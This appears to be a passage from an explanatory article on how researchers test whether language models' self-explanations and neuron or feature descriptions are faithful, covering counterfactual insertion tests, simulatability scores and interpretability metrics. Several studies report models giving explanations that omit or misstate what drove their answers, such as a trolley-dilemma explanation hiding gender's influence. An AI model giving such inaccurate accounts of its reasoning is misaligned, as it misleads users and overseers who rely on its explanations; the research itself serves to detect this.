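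Even these results may be weak evidence about faithfulness, because the model was not explaining its own decisions. Dhaini and colleagues used questions that the model had got wrong, and had it explain the correct answer instead of its own.

### What a pass and a failure establish

A model fails the counterfactual test when its answer changes after text is inserted into the input and its explanation doesn't mention that text. This shows that the insertion changed the answer only if the model would have given the same answer to the original input again. Siegel and colleagues ensured this by always taking the model's most probable next word. Parcalabescu and Frank sampled the models' words at random, and most of the tests' results varied considerably between runs.

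Failing the test doesn't prove that the explanation is false. The Qwen model may really have inferred that the man was outdoors because he was sweeping, after the word "greyish" somehow made it more likely to draw that inference. The explanation would then be incomplete, which still matters to a reader who wants to know why the model didn't judge the man to be clearly outdoors before the input was changed.

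Passing on one input shows only that the explanation contains the inserted word, possibly in the wrong role. A clearly positive CCT over thousands of insertions is stronger evidence, because a model can't get a positive score by mentioning every inserted word. It means a reader can learn something from the explanations about which insertions mattered. Researchers use an observer to test separately whether readers learn enough to predict the model's answers.

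Either result also applies only to the kind of change the tester made. Most of these studies inserted random adjectives and adverbs, so a model could do well on all of them even if its explanations don't mention that it treats applicants differently by religion. To check for this, a company would have to change only the applicant's religion. Siegel and colleagues cite a study that compared pairs of inputs in this way for hiring, loans and university admissions. In eight leading LLMs, it found influences that the explanations left out, including gender, race, religion and how formally the applicant wrote.

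## Scoring explanations by whether they help predict the model

A simulatability test can catch an explanation that misstates a word's role, which the inserted-word test cannot. Suppose an explanation presents long service as a reason why an employee will quit, but long service makes the model more likely to predict that the employee will stay. An observer who trusts the explanation will predict the model's output incorrectly. The basic score, the simulatability gain, is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it.

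### Explanations that give away the answer

If the observer has to predict the same output that the explanation is about, an explanation like the one about the Western Grebe can score well by revealing that output. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues use a second model, the simulator, as the observer and correct for this problem in three steps.

1. Give the simulator only the explanation, without the input. If it predicts the output correctly, the explanation counts as leaking the answer.
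2. Calculate the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
3. Average the two gains with equal weight, however many explanations each group contains.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The ordinary gain is 27 percentage points, mostly because so many explanations leak. The adjusted gain weights the two groups equally, so it is (35 − 5) / 2 = 15 points.

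Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good reason often shows which answer it supports. The adjustment only stops a method from scoring well by leaking more often. The correction is rough because a simulator choosing among three labels will sometimes pick the right one by chance, even when the explanation reveals nothing. Hase and colleagues mention the simulator's probability for the label as a finer measure.

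Another solution is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different input, since the original answer doesn't determine the new one. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied it to LLMs in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), using follow-up questions written by an LLM. The penguin question, which tests the explanation that all birds can fly, is similar.

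Their score was the observer's accuracy with the explanation. But without a baseline, a high score may only mean that the model was easy to predict anyway. Some follow-up questions also depend on things that have little to do with the quality of the explanation. In one of their examples, the model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

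### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add a baseline and choose the counterfactual inputs differently. Their test has five steps:

1. The explained model receives an input, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers select a similar input as the counterfactual.
3. A simulator receives both inputs and the model's original answer, and predicts its answer to the counterfactual input.
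4. The simulator makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The explained model answers the counterfactual input, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The simulator already knows the original answer in step 3, so an explanation that merely repeats it adds no information. The score is

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

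The denominator is the largest possible improvement. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference on average, and a negative score means they made predictions worse on average.

If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. If they raise it from 0.90 to 0.93, the gain is also 0.30 (0.03 / 0.10). Errors fall by three tenths in both cases, but out of 100 predictions, that means a drop from 30 errors to 21 in the first case and from 10 to 7 in the second. The normalized gain doesn't show how well the simulator can predict the model once it has the explanations, which may be what a user cares about most.

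The score is also less stable when the baseline is high. With 100 predictions, one more correct prediction would raise it by about 0.03 in the first case and by 0.10 in the second. The score also reflects only the net change in correct predictions. Accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.79 whether the explanations corrected nine predictions and made none wrong, or corrected 14 and made five others wrong.

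### The test of 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 LLMs from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven tabular datasets. Six cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees who quit, income and a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a vehicle will kill one of two groups.

A program turned each row into a short description with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an employee is likely to leave soon. The counterfactual inputs were other rows from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. These inputs describe combinations that occur in the data, unlike the defendants with impossible values in Kroeger and colleagues' experiment. Moral Machines needed a separate procedure because its scenarios don't have a fixed set of features. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from each dataset,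 7,000 in total, and averaged the results over five simulators: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

The table shows the results for seven of the models. The last column gives the share of explanations with which all five simulators made the wrong prediction.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All simulators wrong |
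|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The normalized gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score. The simulators' predictions with explanations were most accurate for Gemini 3 Flash, but nine models had a higher normalized gain because Gemini 3 Flash was also the easiest model to predict without explanations.

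In the Qwen family, the score rose with every increase in model size, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. This only partly agrees with Siegel and colleagues' finding that larger models give more faithful explanations. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters up to a modest level of ability but not much beyond it.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The normalized gain was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for Moral Machines. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the Moral Machines dilemmas, so a simulator would have predicted the model better without the model's explanations.

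No model could have reached 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question, but this inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum score by assuming a simulator that always predicts a model's most likely answer. The maximum was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B, which scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, which scored 34.9%.

For the Qwen models, the researchers also gave simulators the reasoning that the model had written before answering. This reasoning was about five times as long as the explanation written for the user, but it helped the simulators less. The researchers suggest that this may be because useful information is harder to find in a long text, and because only the explanation prompt includes a request for the important features.

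### Where the gain comes from

Explanations made the simulators less likely to predict wrongly that a model would change its answer. When the model kept its original answer, simulators without the explanation predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the simulator. With the explanation, they did so in 12% to 20% of cases.

Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that explanations correct errors. Explanations do correct errors, but this may not require any insight into the model's criteria. A text in favor of the original answer could just make a simulator more likely to expect the same answer. When gpt-oss-20b was the simulator, explanations lowered the rate of falsely expected changes by 17.2 points and raised overall accuracy by 10.9 points. If the models kept their answers in more than about 63% of the pairs, which is plausible when so few features differ, then gpt-oss-20b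 must have become worse at predicting real changes.

To test whether any plausible explanation would help as much, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that belonged to another company or model family and had given the same answer to the original input. They used the top three models from each family and excluded simulators related to either model.

| Family of the explained model | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another family's explanations | Difference in points |
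|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, and the confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the counterfactual input, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five simulators predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

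Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves, and Li and colleagues' experiment with Qwen and Llama also suggests this. But the outside explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain in the table, so most of the gain doesn't depend on self-knowledge. That part could come from general reasoning about the case, the effect on falsely expected changes, or both.

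The small remaining advantage can't come only from rereading written reasoning, because the Gemma 3 models write none before they answer and still had an advantage. It may not require introspection either. A model that gives a lot of weight to an employee's length of service will probably do so both when it answers and when it explains, even if it has no access to the earlier computation. Whether the advantage comes from introspection hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict the model.

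### Explanations that misled every simulator

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. About 15% of the smallest Qwen model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with roughly 6% to 9% for the commercial models in their main comparison. These figures don't measure how often the explanation caused the error, because the simulators might have been wrong without it and the explained model was sometimes inconsistent.

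One of the clearest examples is a trolley problem in which a vehicle kills four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which again killed the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

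Someone who read only the first explanation would reasonably expect the model to continue straight in both cases. The explanation leaves out the influence of gender and states a principle that the model doesn't follow in the second case.

To find out whether models generally conceal such influences, Mayne and colleagues calculated a relative risk for each feature:

relative risk = share of misleading explanations when the feature changes ÷ share when it doesn't.

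In the income dataset, the relative risk was about 1 for sex, race and age, so changing them did not make misleading explanations more common. The risk was higher for education and occupation. In the breast cancer dataset, it was 1.83 for whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features, and that the explanations weren't concealing social bias. However, a relative risk of 1 could mean that sex and race rarely changed the answer in these tests, so the explanations had little influence to omit.

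### Yes-or-no questions and the choice of simulator

Every question in the study has only two possible answers. A model might raise its estimate of a patient's risk from 55% to 95% and still answer "yes", so a simulator can predict the answer correctly without accounting for that increase. Mayne and colleagues describe extending the method to free text as an open problem. In an appendix, they show that it works on questions that don't come from tables, with an LLM producing the counterfactual inputs.

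They also propose using the score as a training signal, much as Hase and Potts do with their simulator. But they warn that the score is an average, so it can't guarantee that a model will be faithful in a critical case. None of the models had a clear reason to misreport its reasoning, and the results may differ for a model that does.

The result also depends on which model makes the predictions. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a simulator rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of about 23%, though on a smaller sample. A stronger simulator can predict more answers correctly without explanations, and normalization does not fully correct for this. The five simulators ranked the explained models similarly, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparisons between models are therefore probably more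 reliable than the size of any one gain.

### Simulators that bypass explanations

A larger concern is that a model may not be able to replace a person as the simulator. It was trained on so much text that it may predict an output by solving the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) investigated this with classifiers that sort texts such as film reviews, news articles and short biographies.

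They gave an LLM 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some versions, explanations of those outputs. The LLM then had to predict the classifier's output for 20 new texts without explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' test, by contrast, the explanation is about an input very similar to the new one. The explanations were feature attributions, rationales (sentences written by a small LLM) or concepts. Concepts are groups of words that describe patterns inside the classifier, such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" for dentists.

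The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier labeled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that always gives the correct label therefore agrees with the classifier only 50% of the time. This helps the researchers tell when a simulator is solving the task instead of predicting the classifier.

On IMDB film reviews, all four simulators gave the correct label for more than 90% of the reviews when they knew only the class names, but they agreed with the classifier on only about half. Adding explanations did not raise this agreement much, and it was between 45% and 53% with every type of prompt.

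Results on other datasets were less clear. On several, simulators agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time without any examples or explanations. Even a simulator that correctly labels every text the classifier gets right must share at least 40% of the classifier's errors to reach 70%. These errors may be mistakes that anyone could make on an ambiguous text, and a simulator that also makes them will appear to understand the classifier.

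Poché and colleagues then compared the simulators' predictions across the different prompts. On average, any two prompts led to the same prediction for 77% to 90% of the texts, even when one prompt contained explanations and the other only the class names. The explanations therefore often didn't change the prediction. But a simulator can use an explanation and still reach the same answer, so these figures don't measure how often simulators ignored the explanations. Poché and colleagues stress that the evidence doesn't prove the explanations went unused.

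For three of the four simulators, concepts typically raised agreement with the classifier by only one to three points. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. Rationales, the only explanations in full sentences, did not significantly improve any simulator's agreement. But a small LLM wrote them, so they may have contained little information about the classifier.

The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with the words quoted above, while another gave words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that label. Simulators averaged 0.712 with either method. Explanations helped most on an emotion dataset with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own knowledge is less useful.

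Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the scores. An earlier solution replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator had to learn from the examples what each label meant. Poché and colleagues show that such labels bring back leakage. They made up an explanation method that only names the class, for instance by connecting "Class_0" with "surgeon". It reveals nothing about how the classifier decides, but it scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation.

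Their recommendations follow from these results:

- Include many of the explained model's errors, because these separate its behaviour from the correct answer.
- Add a method that only leaks the label, and distrust a ranking that puts it first.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the experiment often enough to get stable results, and report the size of an effect as well as its significance.
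- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The simulators in this study had at most about 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better. The findings also don't invalidate Mayne and colleagues' results, because a simulator that relies on its own knowledge does so with and without the explanation, which makes the gain smaller. The greater danger is that a useful explanation gets a low score because the simulator could predict the model without it, even though a person might have needed it.

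### People and LLMs on the same task

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth gave the prediction task to both people and LLMs. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Participants saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase, they also saw the model's explanation.

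In one case, the original question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model, GPT-4 in the human study, answers "no" and explains that Oscars have a different shape and weight and would get damaged. The follow-up question is whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to match a pin's size, shape and weight.

LLMs wrote three sets of follow-up questions. The other four came from more specific edits to the original question: changing a condition (as in the Oscars example), replacing a word with a related one, changing a quantity such as "all" to "some", or adding background facts. The participants were 28 volunteers, all students or doctoral researchers. Most used LLMs frequently, but only two knew a lot about explainable AI. Hong and Roth evaluated 100 predictions for each of the seven sets in each phase.

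Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of about 5%. The difference is roughly 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Practice may also have contributed, because participants saw the explanations only in the second phase.

Accuracy rose most for added background facts, from 76% to 82%. For changed conditions, as in the Oscars question, it rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Explanations made almost no difference for the questions written by LLMs.

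The two LLMs that did the same task, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1, seemed to benefit far more. Hong and Roth call them judges, although the LLMs predicted answers and did not rate the explanations. An LLM could also decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people always had to choose "yes" or "no".

The table shows the results for GPT-4's explanations, averaged over the seven sets of questions and, for the LLMs, over two kinds of explanation. The last column estimates the results if the LLMs had tossed a coin whenever they declined.

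| Who predicted | Guessed without explanation | Guessed with explanation | Reported gain in points | Gain with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 84% | 30 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 82% | 17 | 9 |

About half of each LLM's reported gain therefore comes from the scoring rule. When the LLMs did guess, their accuracy rose by only two to three points, so explanations mainly made them guess more often. These estimates are approximate because a few published figures are inconsistent. For example, GPT-4.1 reportedly guessed on only 52.8% of the questions but predicted 56.1% correctly. The LLMs also answered many more questions than the participants did.

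Even with coin tosses, the LLMs gained several times as much as people. A researcher who relied on the LLMs would have concluded that GPT-4's explanations are quite useful for predicting its behaviour, while the human results show little or no benefit. As in Mayne and colleagues' study, the stronger LLM gained less than the weaker one, but its predictions were no closer to people's. On questions that both people and the LLM had answered, GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as people in about 60% of cases and GPT-4.1 in about 57%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

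Explanations shifted predictions in opposite directions in the two studies. Mayne and colleagues' simulators expected too many changed answers, and explanations made them expect fewer. Hong and Roth's LLMs tended to repeat the original answer, and explanations usually made them do so less. This is some evidence that explanations do more than reinforce the original answer, although the two studies used very different questions.

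People's confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, a much larger change than in their accuracy. Participants' notes on how they made each prediction suggest why explanations sometimes failed. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that applied to the follow-up question, but they often left out the condition that had changed. Some explanations were persuasive but misleading. One participant switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which the participant took to mean that GPT-4 would also judge police officers to be in danger.

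## Scoring written descriptions of neurons

An explanation can also describe one of a model's internal parts instead of its output. A neuron is a small unit that computes a number, called its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads. A learned feature is a pattern across many neurons, found by a second network, and it also has an activation for each token.

A description such as "this neuron responds to days of the week" is easier to check than an explanation of why a model produced an output, because researchers can run any text through the model and measure the neuron's activations. It is harder to choose which texts to test.

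### Predicting activations from a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. Their method has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and find the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the activations, and have it write a short description of what the neuron responds to.
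3. Give GPT-4 only the description and some excerpts, and have it predict the activation for each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the score.

Step 3 is a simulatability test in which the simulator predicts activations instead of answers. In an invented example, the description is "days of the week":

| | We | meet | every | Tuesday | after | lunch |
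|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.95. GPT-4 missed two weak activations, but they barely affect the score.

OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reports that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts that number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI adds that most of these neurons are not very interesting and that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

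### Why a partly wrong description can score well

Suppose the neuron in the example responds to "Tuesday" but no other day. The description is then mostly wrong, and it scored 0.95 only because the sentence mentions no other day. If the test also includes "We meet every Thursday after lunch", GPT-4 will predict 10 for "Thursday" while the real activation is 0. If the other activations stay the same, the correlation over both sentences falls to 0.54.

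A test will usually miss that a description is too broad, such as "days of the week" for a neuron that responds only to "Tuesday". Bills and colleagues calculated each score from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. The strong excerpts would all contain "Tuesday", so the error would usually show up only if a random excerpt mentioned another day. If 1% of excerpts do, the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Huang and colleagues make the same argument about a neuron that responds to "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001".

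Relying on strong activations can also hide what a description leaves out. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If this neuron also responded weakly to recipes, the examples GPT-4 used to write the description would include no recipes, and the test would probably include none either.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues point out in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) that human evaluations also typically cover only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which makes the results unreliable.

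### Testing what a description covers

Huang and colleagues chose the test text by what each description covers. They took a random sample of 300 neurons from those with scores of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it, and the researchers tested these in sentences. They also searched a large text collection for other words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. This gives two measures:

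precision = tested words that fit the description and activate the neuron ÷ all tested words that fit the description

recall = tested words that fit the description and activate the neuron ÷ all tested words that activate the neuron

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. So on average, more than a third of the words that should have activated a neuron according to its description did not, and half of the words that did activate it were outside the description. One real neuron described as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. It also responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

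The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, so the descriptions contain information about their own neurons. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues intended their high scores to mean only that a description covers the strongest activations.

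These 300 neurons all had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and among them the correlation between the F1 score and the original score was −0.1. A researcher therefore can't find the best of these high-scoring descriptions by picking those with the highest original scores. The original score may still help tell good descriptions from bad ones across a wider range of scores.

Some descriptions were too vague to test precisely. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta. More than 30% of the descriptions in the full collection contain the similarly vague phrase "related to".

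### Whether the neuron does what the description suggests

A neuron can respond to years without helping the model calculate with them. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". To test whether a neuron contributes to this, Huang and colleagues ran the model on the same text but replaced the neuron's activation with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year that the model uses, the output should change to "2001".

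They found no single neuron that had such an effect when changed, so they also changed groups of neurons. On most tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital, the neurons with the highest-scoring relevant descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Descriptions that mentioned numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept in the test inputs had far more effect than those chosen by description or at random, so relevant neurons existed, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

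These results don't prove that the descriptions were wrong about what activates the neurons. OpenAI acknowledges that the method covers only a neuron's response to text, not its effect on the model. In its example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be counting sentences or signalling that the next word needs a capital letter.

### Detection and fuzzing

Because single neurons are often polysemantic, many researchers now describe learned features instead. They find these with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One autoencoder can have millions of features, so predicting each one's activation on every token would take a lot of compute.

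In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ask an LLM simpler questions instead of having it predict activations. In detection, the LLM reads the description and several excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, and the LLM decides whether these are the ones that activate the feature.

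The table shows their estimates of what it costs to score 100,000 features with 100 excerpts each.

| Score | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The lower cost allows tests on more excerpts, including some that activate the feature only weakly. Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts that activated the feature, ten from each of ten levels of strength, and 100 that did not. They found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were concise but did worse on weaker activations. Descriptions based on the full range covered more cases but were sometimes too broad.

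Detection and fuzzing have different weaknesses. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers, and the description is "the word 'bank'". In fuzzing, an LLM can recognise the right token without knowing that the text has to be about rivers. In detection, it would wrongly choose texts about money if the excerpts include any. But detection doesn't require the LLM to know which token activated the feature, so a description of the general topic may still score well.

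Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular excerpts. The correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With 81 descriptions, the differences could be due to chance, but fuzzing and detection did about as well as simulation, which takes more compute.

Neither of the low-compute scores solves the "Tuesday" problem if the non-activating excerpts are chosen at random, because few random excerpts mention another day. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" scores highly even though it omits the negation. Bills and colleagues had already found a "don't stop" neuron in 2023 and noticed that descriptions tended to be too broad.

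### High scores for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, descriptions of the resulting features had fuzzing scores similar to those for trained models, especially when the models were large.

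These descriptions may well be accurate. Features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. A high score can therefore reflect an accurate description without being evidence that the feature represents anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that random baselines remained competitive with fully trained autoencoders.

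The scores also depend on details of the test. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one detail at a time. They measured

reliability = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features),

which is close to 1 if each feature keeps roughly the same score and close to 0 if the scores are mostly noise. The table shows the results for the two explained models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

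| Score | New random sample of activating text | Same description in different words |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.86 and 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.82 and 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 and 0.16 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

When the text sample changed, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing scores were less sensitive to the sample but changed a lot when only the wording of the description changed. The low reliability may be partly because the features differ little in quality, which leaves little variance between them. Either way, one round of scoring is a poor basis for choosing which descriptions to trust.

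Average scores were more stable. For Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different text collections. But comparing autoencoders by their averages is still risky, because the choice of text, sample, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did.

### Revising descriptions with counterexamples

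When random text doesn't expose an error in a description, a program can search for text that does. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions after seeing the real activations, which raised the scores. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature.

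Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, automate the whole cycle with GPT-5:

1. GPT-5 reads ten strongly activating excerpts and writes four possible descriptions.
2. For each description, it writes a new text that should activate the feature if the description is right.
3. A program runs the text through the explained model and measures the activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the description, or tries a different text.

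Neuronpedia, a public database, listed one feature as English negative contractions with "n't". GPT-5 tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared their revised descriptions with Neuronpedia's in 12 layers of three models, using ten features per layer. When an LLM wrote new text from a description, the average success rate at activating the feature was 0.59 for the revised descriptions and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's. When the task was to predict activations on existing text, the averages were 0.71 and 0.64. The gain was larger on the first test, which is more like the revision process because both involve writing text to activate the feature. Wang and Atanasova's revision loop had a similar advantage on the inserted-word test.

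*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each description on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. For one feature, the original description was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. The revised description added that the texts were in informal French, which the feature mainly responded to.

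Their overall results are less convincing. They ranked each original description against up to four revisions, and a revision came first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time, so these percentages don't show that a typical revision is better than the original.

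### A score with near misses

In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues, in *From Input to Output*, built counterexamples into the score itself. An LLM reads the description and writes some texts that should activate the feature and some near misses that should not. The score is

S = 2AB / (A + B),

where A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B is the share of near misses that do not.

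The feature that responds only to "Tuesday" scores poorly with the description "days of the week". If two of ten sentences about days mention Tuesday, A is 0.2. If the near misses are about months and none activates the feature, B is 1 and the score is 0.33, so the description no longer looks good. A description that is too narrow lowers B. If a feature responds to every day but is described as "Tuesday", near misses about Thursday will activate it even though they don't match the description.

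On 100 features of Gemma 2, revision raised the average score from 82.1% to 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for Han and colleagues' method. The revising system received this score as feedback, so the comparison favours it. The near misses also include only what an LLM identifies as similar to the description, so they would probably not reveal that a feature for days of the week also responds to something in a sentence about Philadelphia.

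### Whether high-scoring descriptions are useful

Developers can use features to steer a model by amplifying a feature while the model writes, for example to make it write about cake. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders and compared their detection scores with how well their features worked for steering, as rated by an LLM judge. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that in a pair of these autoencoders, the one with the higher detection score is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers selected the features with the largest effect on the model's next word, steering improved but no longer correlated with the detection score.

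Liu and colleagues' results suggest that an accurate description of what activates a feature can be a poor guide to its effects. They describe both what activates a feature and what the model tends to write when someone amplifies it. In their illustration, a feature responds to words about cats but makes the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". For 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions were not equivalent in meaning. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input.

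Steering experiments measure what a feature does, but not whether its description helps people. In studies with human participants, people have mostly rated descriptions. For example, two researchers rated descriptions of 40 of Liu and colleagues' features, and 100 participants rated explanations of neurons in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025). Apparently, no published experiment has had researchers complete a task, such as finding the cause of a model's error, both with high-scoring descriptions and with low-scoring ones or none. Recruiting participants would be hard because these descriptions are meant for people who build or analyse models, and few others know enough about a model's training to use them.

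## How people decide when the explanation is wrong

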